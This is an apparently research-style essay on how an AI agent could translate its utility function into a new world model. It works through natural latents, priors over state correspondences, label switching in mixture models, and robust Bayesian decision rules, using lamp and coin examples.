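Their worked example has a coin of unknown bias, with all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the two batches often have different majorities.

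The theorem then implies that the bias determines Carol's majority result to within about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose because it counts the error for both batches, although the error for the first is zero. Wentworth and Lorell note that tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits.

The bounds get worse as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 die rolls, for example, as two observations of 500 rolls each.

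### Why utilities over natural latents escape the prior

Natural latents and the predictive span are closely connected. In a finite state model like de Blanc's, with a fixed sequence of actions, the hidden state at any moment mediates between the earlier and the later observations. If there is a natural latent over these two sets of observations, the first theorem implies that it is a function of the hidden state, at least for states that can occur, and redundancy implies that it is also a function of the later observations.

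For each value λ of the natural latent, the rows of W for all the later observations that indicate λ add up to a row that is 1 for each old state in which the latent has the value λ and 0 for the others. Any utility that depends on the state only through the latent is a weighted sum of these rows, so it lies in the predictive span and its translation does not depend on the prior.

This works for any function of the latent, however irregular, because the agent can recognise each value separately. But a quantity can be in the span even if no natural latent reveals it. For example, if a machine destroys each coin after one toss, the chance of heads is still in the span, but no natural latent reveals it because no coin is observed twice.

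The span test needs only averages over many trials, whereas a natural latent must be readable in each one. Suppose the three kinds of coin are equally likely and the agent can toss the same coin repeatedly. Fairness enters the span as soon as two tosses are possible. But each toss on its own leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the coin's kind. If each observation is instead a batch of ten tosses, it leaves only about 0.007 bits, and the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent.

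*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to human values. People express their values using their own high-level concepts, so an AI system meant to pursue those values has to find the same concepts in its own model. If the concepts are natural latents, the theorem implies that the system's model contains them. The theorem doesn't specify which function of the system's variables to use, but redundancy helps because the system can compare candidates with what the observations indicate.

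### When there is no natural latent

Exact natural latents are rare. *Natural Latents* shows that one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some deterministic constraint between them, meaning some f₁(X₁) that always equals f₂(X₂). A little noise is enough to rule this out. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are readings from two sensors, and every reading of one can occur with every reading of the other. Then f₁ and f₂ must be constant, and conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so the readings must already be independent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the interesting cases in practice are approximate.

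Many useful hidden variables are good mediators but far from redundant. In factor analysis, for example, psychologists explain people's scores on several tests by an underlying factor such as general ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes an indeterminacy in recovering such factors that remains even when their number is known and their orientation is fixed.

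Suppose there are three measurements, each equal to a normally distributed factor plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the factor. Together, the measurements account for 75 per cent of the factor's variance. If we keep the part of the factor they account for and reverse the sign of the rest, we get a second factor that explains the measurements equally well, but its correlation with the first is only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Two agents could therefore agree about every measurement and both want to raise "the factor", but have goals that are only moderately related. With 99 measurements, the correlation between the two factors would be 0.98.

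Much of the work on natural latents since 2025 has been about approximate cases. An older definition, the stochastic natural latent, relaxes redundancy. It requires only that you can learn as much about the variable from either observation alone as from both together, which may still leave the variable uncertain. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gives the example of a bathroom mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, you can learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is. The corresponding deterministic variable would be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

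In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one. The 2025 post claimed to prove that this also holds approximately. Such a result would be useful because stochastic natural latents are easier to test for in data, but the translation theorem uses deterministic ones. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that Alfred and Jeremy worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw in one step. The translation theorem didn't rely on that proof.

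A new proof followed in August 2026. Its first version allowed the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771 from the stochastic to the deterministic variable, and later refinements cut this to 96. Numerical experiments suggest the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 96, a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error below 0.96 bits. This bound is almost useless for a yes-or-no variable, which never has more than one bit of uncertainty.

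The tolerance for error also doesn't cover small disagreements between the agents' predictions. Suppose Bob is certain that two readings will both be zero, while Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that both will show the same random string of 10,000 bits. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. The string is a natural latent for Alice, with an uncertainty of about 10 bits, but Bob needs no hidden variable and has nothing to translate the string into.

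The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose two sensors each show an independent random bit in the morning and repeat it in the evening. If X₁ is the morning readings and X₂ is the evening readings, the two bits together are a natural latent, so a goal about either bit will carry over to any model that explains how the evening readings resemble the morning ones. But if X₁ is both readings from the first sensor and X₂ is both readings from the second, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The only natural latent is then a constant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a goal about either bit will carry over.

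## Sources of a prior over correspondences and the utilities they produce

When a utility function lies outside the predictive span, part of its translation has to come from the agent's conditional prior, because once we know the determined part, the data tell us nothing more about the rest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general rule. Reasonable arguments support several kinds of prior, and for an agent that values fairness and sees heads on half of its single tosses, these priors give utilities from about 0.1 to 1.

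### Priors that ignore labels

The names of states are arbitrary, so a translation arguably shouldn't depend on them. This is de Blanc's first condition for φ. He also wants φ to be an isomorphism whenever the two models are isomorphic. No procedure that returns a single map can meet both conditions if the old model has an automorphism that moves at least one state.

To prove this, let S be the permutation matrix of the automorphism. The rows of φ stand for old states, so if we relabel those states with a permutation P, a procedure that ignores labels must return Pφ instead of φ. Now relabel them with S. This leaves every transition and output matrix exactly as it was, so the procedure receives the same input as before and must return the same φ. Therefore

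φ = Sφ

Multiplying both sides on the right by the isomorphism's inverse gives S = I, so the automorphism moves nothing, which contradicts the assumption.

De Blanc's third condition, that nearly isomorphic models should get a nearly isomorphic φ, also fails. Under the equation, each column must give equal weight to the states that S exchanges, so a state that S moves never gets a weight above one half, even when the models match perfectly.

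The old utility function U can't break the tie, even though it distinguishes on from off in the sealed lamp, because the new model has the same symmetry and no utilities yet. Swapping the names of new states 1 and 2 changes none of the procedure's inputs, including U, so the two columns of φ must be equal.

A procedure could choose at random among correspondences that fit equally well. De Blanc's hill climbing does this by accident, since its random starting numbers determine whether it ends at the identity or the swap. Two copies of the same agent could therefore end up with opposite preferences. A procedure could also select one representative from each class of equivalent correspondences, but Florens and Simoni note that in general there is no constructive rule for doing so.

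A Bayesian agent can instead give φ and Sφ the same prior probability. They also have the same likelihood, so they keep equal probabilities forever, and the posterior mean map M satisfies SM = M. If this holds for every automorphism, then

UM = ŪM

where Ū replaces the utility of each old state with the average over all the states that automorphisms can exchange it with. An agent that wanted the lamp on now gives both new states a utility of 0.5 and doesn't care which one it is in. In the version of the corridor with random steps, standing at either end is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps its preference for ends but not its preference for the right one.

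Statisticians call a closely related effect label switching. It occurs in mixture models, where each data point comes from one of several groups but nobody has recorded which. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, fitted two groups with the same prior to measurements of 1,000 crabs. The two groups therefore had equal posterior means, and every crab had a probability close to one half of belonging to group 1, even though the posterior had two clear peaks. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, calls the results of averaging over the labelings "nonsensical answers". Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, derives the equality of the means from the symmetry of the prior and the likelihood, so it holds for any data. The estimated share of each of two groups is also always one half, according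 to the documentation of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics.

The usual remedy is to break the symmetry, for example by requiring that group 1 has the lowest mean, group 2 the next lowest, and so on. Jasra and colleagues compared this with an algorithm that relabels the samples so that they agree as well as possible about which data points belong together. They used the speeds of 82 galaxies, in thousands of kilometres per second, and six groups:

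| Group | Symmetric prior | Ordered means | Relabelling algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.18 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 21.18 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 21.18 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 21.18 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 21.18 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 21.18 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

The figure for the symmetric prior is calculated from their results. Relabelling only rearranges the six means within each sample, so it can't change the overall average.

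Jasra and colleagues stress that an ordering constraint changes the prior. For six means, it multiplies the old prior by 6! = 720 where the means are in order and sets it to zero elsewhere. They make the same point about relabelling algorithms, which they regard as an automatic way to impose a constraint. The choice of algorithm can also matter. Papastamoulis applied eight methods to 240 counts of a fetal lamb's movements, using a model with four hidden states. Pairs of methods agreed on about 72 to 99.6 per cent of the counts.

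Statisticians can often avoid the problem by asking only questions that don't depend on the groups' arbitrary labels. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives the example of the share of the group with the largest variance, which has a definite answer even though the mean of "group 1" does not. An agent can do the same only if its utility function treats interchangeable states alike. The lamp agent's utility function doesn't, because its designers had a reason to prefer on to off.

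### Flat priors

The coin has no automorphism, so ignoring labels places no restriction on its prior. A common next step is the principle of indifference, which treats all maps as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. To see how much this choice matters, we can compare it with other members of the Dirichlet family. A Dirichlet(a, b, c) prior has a density proportional to

x₁^(a−1) x₂^(b−1) x₃^(c−1)

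where the x's are the weights on two-headed, two-tailed and fair coins. Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) is flat. Dirichlet(1, 1, 3) is what an agent with a flat prior would believe after inspecting two coins and finding both fair, and Dirichlet(3, 3, 1) is what it would believe after finding two trick coins of each kind.

If half of the tosses are heads, the weight f on fair coins has a conditional density proportional to f^(c−1) (1 − f)^(a+b−2). For an agent that values fairness, the translated utility then approaches

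U' = c / (a + b + c − 1)

The table shows how slowly or quickly it gets there:

| Prior | No tosses | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.5 |
| Dirichlet(1, 1, 3) | 0.6 | 0.699 | 0.744 | 0.75 |
| Dirichlet(3, 3, 1) | 0.143 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Flat over f and t | 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.811 | 1 |

Two imaginary fair coins are enough to raise the limit from 0.5 to 0.75, and no number of real tosses will undo this.

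The prior in the last row is also flat, but in different coordinates. The agent describes the new state by f and by the share t of trick coins that are two-headed, and treats every pair (f, t) as equally likely. This seems just as neutral as treating all combinations of the three weights as equally likely. But under this prior, seeing heads half of the time keeps favouring higher values of f, so with indirect learning the utility keeps rising slowly towards 1. After a million tosses it is only about 0.87.

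*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives the textbook example of the problem, which is that a flat prior on a probability is not flat on its log odds. According to *GMM is Inadmissible Under Weak Identification* (2022), a flat prior stays flat under linear changes of coordinates but generally not under other changes. Replacing the three weights with h and f is a linear change, so the answer stays at 0.5, but the change to f and t is not linear.

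The standard alternative is Jeffreys' prior, which gives equivalent results in all coordinates. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how well the data can distinguish neighbouring parameter values. This formula doesn't define a prior on a ridge, because single tosses can't distinguish neighbouring values of f at all, which makes the determinant zero everywhere.

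The agent could calculate Jeffreys' prior for a better experiment that it can't perform, but it would have to choose which experiment to imagine. If it imagines tossing each coin twice, the prior at h = 0.5 is proportional to 1/((2 − f)√f), and the utility of fairness tends to 0.40. If it imagines looking at both faces of each coin, the prior is Dirichlet(½, ½, ½), and the utility reaches about 0.73 after 10,000 real tosses and tends to 1. The utility therefore no longer depends on the coordinates, but it does depend on the imagined experiment. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) quotes the statisticians Bernardo and Smith: "There is no 'objective' prior that represents ignorance".

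Another option is to choose a prior for h first and then spread the probability evenly along each ridge. Economists do something similar with structural vector autoregressions, models of how shocks spread through an economy. They often know only the signs of some effects, so many parameter values fit equally well. *Large SVARs* (2025) objects that under such a "conditionally uniform" prior, adding a restriction changes the relative probability of parameter values that the restriction allows. In its example, one researcher's prior favours one set of responses over another by about two to one, while the prior of a colleague who uses different restrictions favours the second set. *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs* (2026) raises the same objection.

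In the coin example, ruling out some columns can change the relative density of two others. Suppose all values of h are equally likely, and two columns have f = 0.1, one at h = 0.5 and the other at h = 0.1. Their ridges have lengths 1 and 0.2, so the second column has five times the density of the first. If the agent rules out every f above 0.5, the first ridge shrinks to 0.5 and the ratio falls to 2.5, although both columns are still allowed. With an ordinary prior over all the columns, the ratio would have stayed the same. For the coin, this matters only while the agent is unsure of h.

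### Choosing the most spread-out map

An agent could instead select the highest-entropy point on the ridge rather than average over it. This point is the map that spreads its weight most evenly over the old states, and the usual argument for choosing it is that it adds the least information beyond what the data require. For the coin at h = 0.5, the map is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so fairness is worth 0.33.

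The entropy term in this method acts as a prior, even when its weight is small. Suppose the agent maximises the average log likelihood per toss plus ε times the entropy of the column. If half of the tosses are heads, the answer is 1/3 for every positive ε, because the likelihood is constant along the ridge and the entropy term alone determines the choice there. The choice becomes undetermined again only when ε = 0.

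After n tosses, the extra term is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by exp(nε × entropy). This factor acts like a prior that favours spread-out maps, except that it grows stronger as the data accumulate. If an agent instead kept a fixed prior proportional to exp(λ × entropy) and averaged over the ridge, its utility would approach the flat prior's 0.5 as λ fell to zero. The choice of 1/3 persists because the agent using the extra term takes the single highest point instead of averaging.

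A more developed version comes from Allahverdyan, who replaces the log likelihood with

L_β = (1/β) Σ_y p(y) log Σ_x p(x, y)^β

where x is hidden, y is observed, p(y) is the observed frequency of y and p(x, y) is the model's joint probability. At β = 1 this is the ordinary log likelihood. For β close to 1, it is approximately the log likelihood plus (1 − β) times the average entropy of x given y. A β slightly below 1 therefore selects the tied fit with the highest average entropy, and a β slightly above 1 selects the one with the lowest.

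In one of Allahverdyan's examples, the data determine only the product of two quantities between 0 and 1, one for the hidden variable's bias and one for the sensor's reliability. If the product is 0.25, approaching β = 1 from below gives 0.5 for both quantities. Above 1, one of them is 1 and the other is 0.25. Allahverdyan prefers the equal solution because the extreme ones imply that the hidden variable can be recovered without error. If both quantities are 0.5, the best guess of the hidden variable is right only 75 per cent of the time. This is a good argument against overconfidence, but if one of the quantities were in fact 1, the equal solution would understate how accurately the hidden variable can be recovered.

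He also reports that, in simulations, a β slightly below 1 beats choosing a tied fit at random or averaging many such choices. But any such simulation must draw the true parameters from some distribution, which acts as a prior. In another of his examples, the hidden and observed variables are continuous and the data determine only the ratio of two parameters. For β < 1, the method gives no finite estimate until the user assumes an upper limit for one of them, and the estimate then equals that limit.

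The answer also depends on which entropy the agent maximises. Allahverdyan's version uses the uncertainty about the kind of coin after seeing a toss. At h = 0.5, this uncertainty is greatest when half of the coins are fair, so the utility is 0.5 instead of 0.33. For a β just above 1, "all fair" and "all trick coins" tie, because in both cases the kind of coin is certain after the toss.

The utility also depends on how the designers divided the old model into states. Suppose they had listed fair coins from odd years and fair coins from even years as separate states with the same utility. The most even column would then be (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), and fairness would be worth 0.5, even though neither the coins nor what the designers wanted had changed. For the same reason, a flat prior over the four weights would give 0.67 instead of 0.5.

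### Simplicity

A simplicity prior gives a map a probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description in some fixed language. If one map is k bits shorter than another, the odds in its favour are 2^k to 1. Suppose the only candidates for the coin are "all fair" and "an even mixture of trick coins". The utility of fairness is then

2^k / (2^k + 1)

where k is the number of bits by which "all fair" is shorter. It is 0.89 for k = 3 and 0.11 for k = −3.

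All the maps on a ridge make the same predictions, so the agent can't prefer a simpler one on the usual grounds that complicated hypotheses tend to fit the noise in past data and therefore predict badly. It needs some other reason to think the simpler translation is better, such as a belief that the designers tended to have simple things in mind.

Description lengths also depend on the language. Suppose one language describes the identity map for the lamp in 10 fewer bits than the swap because it lists the new states in the same order as the old ones. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 for the identity, and an agent that wants the lamp on gives state 1 a utility of 0.999 and state 2 a utility of 0.001. A language that lists the new states in the opposite order gives the same odds for the swap, so two agents that differ only in the order of this list would prefer opposite states, each with high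 confidence.

For ordinary prediction, this dependence on the choice of language is tolerable. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language can change the length of any description only by a limited amount, which enough data will overcome. More data cannot correct the choice between maps on the same ridge, because they fit the data equally well. If one map's description is k bits shorter than another's, it is certain to remain shorter in a new language only if k exceeds the combined length of the translators in both directions, which could easily be thousands of bits for ordinary programming languages.

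### Preferences about utility functions

A further possibility is to judge the translated utility function instead of the map. One informal proposal gives the agent "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what its utility function should be like. It offers three examples:

- smoothness: states that the agent's actions easily turn into one another should have similar utilities;
- symmetry: if a rearrangement of the states is compatible with the effects of all the actions, it should leave the utilities unchanged;
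- simplicity: a short, fast program should be able to calculate the utilities.

The motivating example is an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9, whose utility equals its position. It then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. Translating each new position x to the old position that contains it gives a staircase-shaped utility function, with a jump every ten positions. The proposal is instead to choose the U' that best satisfies the meta-preferences and still averages to the old utility over each block of ten. The straight line x/10 − 0.45 meets the averaging requirement and has no jumps.

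In this example, the old utility function determines everything except the details within each block. On a ridge it determines less, and these meta-preferences can then favor a constant utility function, which no longer expresses the goal. A constant function is smooth, has every symmetry and needs only a very short program. In the lamp example, a constant function is available if blends of the two maps are allowed. If only the identity and the swap are allowed, the two resulting functions are mirror images, so they are equally smooth and symmetric. One is simpler than the other only if the programming language happens to give it a shorter program.

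Similarly, suppose an agent values fair coins, and a dial changes a machine's frequency of heads, h, from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each setting, the data allow any utility from 0 to twice the smaller of h and 1 − h. The utility must be 0 at both ends of the dial, so the smoothest function within these limits is 0 everywhere, which amounts to deciding that no machine ever contains a fair coin.

The proposal leaves the designer to specify the meta-preferences along with the original utility function, and doesn't claim that mathematics can find the right ones. For example, an agent may be cautious about gambling with one resource and then discover another that it had no concept of. Its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious to be with the new resource, so the designer must already have settled this in some more general way. Smoothness and symmetry refer only to states and actions,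 which every model has, so they need no translation, but the designer must still decide their relative importance.

### Asking the designers

The priors so far use only the two models, the utility function and general principles. Designers can also tell the agent what they meant. If s is such a statement, the posterior becomes

P(φ | D, s) ∝ P(D | φ) P(s | φ) P(φ)

assuming that the statement and the data are independent given φ. The factor P(s | φ) can vary along the ridge even though P(D | φ) doesn't. Suppose a designer points to the lamp in state 1 and says "that is on", and such statements are right 95 per cent of the time. This multiplies the odds for the identity by 19. Three independent statements multiply them by 6,859, which is enough to overturn odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the swap.

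In the parallel case of mixture models, *Anchored Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2018) assigns a few data points to particular groups in advance, which breaks the symmetry and gives each label a meaning. Anchoring one point in each of k − 1 of the k groups is enough, according to *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models* (2019). One method in that paper uses an algorithm to choose the anchor points. That works for a statistician who only needs consistent labels, but the agent needs someone who knows which state is on to choose them.

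For the coin, suppose half of the tosses are heads and the designers inspect some coins at random and report correctly which are fair. If 80 per cent are, the utilities of fairness under the three Dirichlet priors become:

| Coins inspected | Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | Dirichlet(1, 1, 3) | Dirichlet(3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.798 | 0.764 |

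A hundred inspections nearly remove a disagreement that endless tosses would have left untouched.

It seems better to use the designers' statements to build a prior over maps than to turn them into a fixed rule that excludes any map that conflicts with them, since designers can be mistaken and a prior of zero could never be corrected. Jasra and colleagues make a similar point about mixture models, arguing that expert opinion is better used to build a prior than to choose the constraint on the model.

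The weak point is P(s | φ). The old model describes only coins, so the agent needs a separate model of how the designers choose their words. If they call 80 per cent of the coins fair, it may be that 80 per cent are fair and they label them correctly, or that every coin is a trick coin and they mislabel 80 per cent of them. Both explanations fit the tosses and the labels equally well. The agent can choose between them only if it has some other reason to trust the designers, such as a record of their labels on coins that it was able to toss twice.

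## Choosing actions when the prior settles the utility

The designers' statements can narrow the choice of map without settling it, and the agent still has to act. The sealed lamp, whose sensor always gives the same reading, is small enough to work through completely. The agent gives a utility of 1 to the lamp being on and 0 to its being off. Let p be the agent's probability for the identity, which counts new state 1 as on, as opposed to the swap, which counts state 2 as on. Let q be its probability that the lamp is now in state 1, and assume that the two are independent. The agent can wait or toggle the lamp once. The expected utilities are

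wait: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

toggle: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and waiting beats toggling by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

So the prior affects the choice only if the agent thinks one map is more likely than the other and one state is more likely than the other. An agent that finds the lamp's two states equally likely expects 0.5 from either action, whatever it believes about the maps, and so does an agent that knows the state but finds the maps equally likely. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.74 and toggling 0.26. A second agent with p = 0.1 and the same q has these values reversed, so it toggles, and no sensor reading will ever make the two agents agree.

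### One prior or one map

Expected utility changes smoothly with the prior. If the agent knows the lamp is in state 1, waiting has expected utility p, so raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the value of waiting by 0.02. An agent that uses only the most probable map values waiting at 0 when p is 0.49 and at 1 when p is 0.51.

If the only actions are toggling and waiting, the two agents behave identically, since both switch from toggling to waiting at p = 0.5. A third action can make them choose differently. Suppose the agent can exchange its lamp for another that is on with probability 0.7, whichever map is right. At p = 0.6, an expected-utility agent accepts, but the agent with a single map refuses because it has rounded 0.6 up to certainty. A single map does preserve the structure of the old model, but this is a weak reason to act on it, since the agent needs the map only for its utilities.

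Expected utility ranks any two actions, and a plan made before the data arrive agrees with the choice the agent would make afterwards. The usual complaint is about the prior, since the figure of 0.74 is the same whether p = 0.9 came from a designer's testimony or from the order in which a programming language lists the states.

### Replacing the prior with a set

An agent that can't justify one conditional prior could use many. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) keep a single prior for the part of the model that data can revise. They replace the conditional prior, which they call unrevisable, with the set of all distributions over the ridge, and report the extremes across the resulting posteriors.

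The lower posterior probability of a claim is the probability that the claim holds along the whole ridge, because a worst-case conditional prior would put all its weight on any point where the claim fails. The upper posterior probability is the probability that the claim holds somewhere on the ridge. In the example of the coin that the agent can toss only once, suppose the agent values fairness and sees 90 heads in 100 tosses. Whatever its conditional prior, it should be at least 99.9 per cent sure that the state's utility is below 0.5. But depending on that prior, its probability that the utility exceeds 0.1 could be anything from 0 to about 99 per cent.

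The set of posterior means runs from the expected value of the lowest utility that the data allow to the expected value of the highest. If half of the tosses are heads, and the agent keeps the beliefs about the frequency of heads that a flat prior over columns implies, the utility of fairness lies between 0 and 0.92 after 100 tosses and between 0 and 0.99 after 10,000. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under mild conditions, this interval converges to the range that the data allow, with any gaps filled in. In the lamp example, the utility of state 1 is either 0 or 1, so the posterior means fill the interval from 0 to 1.

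Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose measuring how much a single prior adds by the fraction by which it shortens the credible interval, compared with the interval that holds for every conditional prior. For the coin at half heads, with 90 per cent intervals and unlimited data, a flat prior over columns shortens the interval by 10 per cent. A prior equivalent to having inspected two fair coins shortens it by 46 per cent. They recommend reporting the results from both the single prior and the many priors, and decline to argue that anyone ought to use many priors instead of one.

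Kline and Tamer (2015), in *Bayesian Inference in a Class of Partially Identified Models*, put no prior on the ridge. They calculate the posterior probability that the set of allowed values has some property, for example that all the utility functions consistent with people's behaviour share a feature. An agent can use this method to calculate the probability that every fitting map ranks its actions the same way. Suppose it wants two-headed coins and must pick one of two machines, one showing heads half the time and the other 80 per cent of the time. The first machine is worth between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8, so the second is better under every fitting map. With flat priors for the two frequencies, the agent's probability that all the maps give the same ranking is about 83 per cent after 100 tosses on each machine, and over 99.9 per cent after 1,000. If it wants fair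 coins instead, the ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.4, and the maps never all give the same ranking.

Allowing every distribution over the ridge may go too far. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a precise prior and complete ambiguity can both misdescribe what someone believes. A person may have a rough idea of where on the ridge the answer lies, without trusting the exact shape of any distribution, and may find it silly to consider a prior that puts everything on one extreme point. Their proposal starts from a benchmark prior and adds every conditional prior within a Kullback-Leibler divergence λ of it. For a given action, the worst prior in this set is the benchmark with each point reweighted by

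exp(loss / κ)

where the constant κ depends on λ. It shifts probability towards the points where that action does badly.

For the lamp, a benchmark of p = 0.617 with λ = 0.206 gives a set containing every p from 0.3 to 0.9. Once λ reaches 0.96, the set contains every p from 0 to 1 and the benchmark no longer matters. If a benchmark gave the swap zero probability, every prior in the set would too, however large λ is.

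No observation determines λ either. Giacomini and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking what range of averages seems reasonable for some quantity the person knows about. This is sensible, but the range then comes first and λ only reproduces it. Other constructions can produce the same range from a different starting point. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews one that mixes a base prior with an arbitrary one. A base of p = 0.75, with 60 per cent of the weight on the arbitrary prior, also gives 0.3 to 0.9.

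### Acting on a set

Suppose the agent knows that the lamp is in state 1 and considers every p from 0.3 to 0.9. If it waits with probability w and toggles otherwise, its expected utility is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A maximin agent chooses w to maximize the lowest of these values. A minimax-regret agent chooses w to minimize its largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action for a given p. The regret is 0.8(1 − w) at p = 0.9 and 0.4w at p = 0.3. These are equal at w = 2/3, so the agent chooses that value.

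| Choice | Probability of waiting | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Always toggle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Maximin offers a guarantee, which may be what matters to a designer who mostly fears the worst translation. But it ignores almost everything about the set. Any range with 0.5 strictly inside it leads to the same even gamble, even a range from 0.49 to 1, where waiting is better under nearly all the priors. For that range, minimax regret would give waiting a probability of 0.98. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, prefer regret for a similar reason, noting earlier findings that minimax loss gives trivial recommendations in choices between two treatments.

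One problem with regret is that its advice depends on what we compare the agent with. In the table, we compare it with an agent that is sure of the correct p. If we instead compare it with one that knows which map is right, and therefore always gets 1, regret is 1 minus utility, so the rule becomes maximin.

The advice also depends on options that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent can't randomise. It then waits, because the largest regret is 0.4 for waiting and 0.8 for toggling. Now suppose it also has an action worth 2 if the swap is right and −0.5 if the identity is right. The largest regret from waiting rises to 0.95, while toggling stays at 0.8 and the new action has 1.15. The agent now toggles, even though it rejects the new action.

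Randomising seems odd for a single lamp. Once the die comes up "toggle", toggling is again worth anything from 0.1 to 0.7, so an agent that wants a guarantee has reason to roll again. Randomising makes more sense for many lamps because the probability can also stand for a fraction of the population, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note. With 300 lamps in state 1, toggling half of them and waiting with the rest leaves exactly 150 on under either map.

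They also show that, when a rule uses a set of priors, the plan chosen before the data arrive can differ from the choice the same criterion recommends afterwards. When the data are precise but reveal little about which action is better, many plans are optimal in advance. In their setting, the best choice after the data arrive is unique and randomised whenever either action could still be better. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read note in their 2021 review that choosing afterwards may also produce an inadmissible rule, meaning that some other rule never does worse and sometimes does better. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) continues this line of work, judging rules by expected regret when the better of two treatments may remain unknown.

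Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, offer a compromise that is easier to calculate. For each action, they find the largest regret anywhere on the ridge, average it over the posterior for the determined part, and choose the action with the smallest average. Suppose an agent that values fairness has seen 50 heads in 100 single tosses, and can either take a coin from the machine or accept something worth 0.48. Taking the coin risks a regret of 0.48, since it may be a trick coin. Declining it risks 0.92 − 0.48 = 0.44 on average, so the agent declines. If the agent had treated its best estimate of the frequency of heads as exact, it would have taken the coin, because the coin could then have been worth as much as 1 and declining would have risked 0.52.

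Their rule needs no conditional prior, and the effect of the prior for the determined part vanishes in large samples. In this example, though, the rule compares 0.48 with 0.46, the midpoint of the range of possible utilities, just as an agent with a flat conditional prior would. Using the rule may therefore have the same effect as choosing a prior, which it was meant to avoid.

Wide sets of priors can also lead to paralysis. If p could be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent can't randomise, then waiting, toggling and smashing the lamp all have a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. A more cautious agent might act only when every prior in the set favours the same action, but then it needs a default for the other cases, and that default determines most of its choices. In ordinary problems the paralysis ends as data shrink the set, but on a ridge it doesn't. The agent can't even discard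 priors for predicting the data badly, because all the priors in the set agree on the determined part and so predicted the data equally well.

An agent that has to keep acting therefore seems better off with a single prior, or with a set of priors narrow enough to rank most of its options. A set is still useful as a warning, because if the ranking of two actions reverses among priors the designers find reasonable, the agent has good reason to ask them before doing anything irreversible.

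### What information is worth

The value of an experiment is the expected utility of the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected utility of the best action without it. If all the maps that fit the data equally well also predict the same results for an experiment, it has no value for settling the utility, and the agent won't give up any expected utility to run it for that purpose.

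It may still be worth something for other reasons. In the lamp example, the better of the two actions is worth

½ + ½ |2p − 1| |2q − 1|

Suppose the box has a stamp that shows which new state the lamp is in, and the old model never mentions stamps. Reading the stamp makes q equal to 0 or 1 and leaves p unchanged. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this raises the expected utility from 0.74 to 0.9, so the agent should give up at most 0.16 in utility to read it. At p = 0.5 it should give up nothing, because both states are equally likely to be the one it wants, and knowing which one the lamp is in doesn't help.

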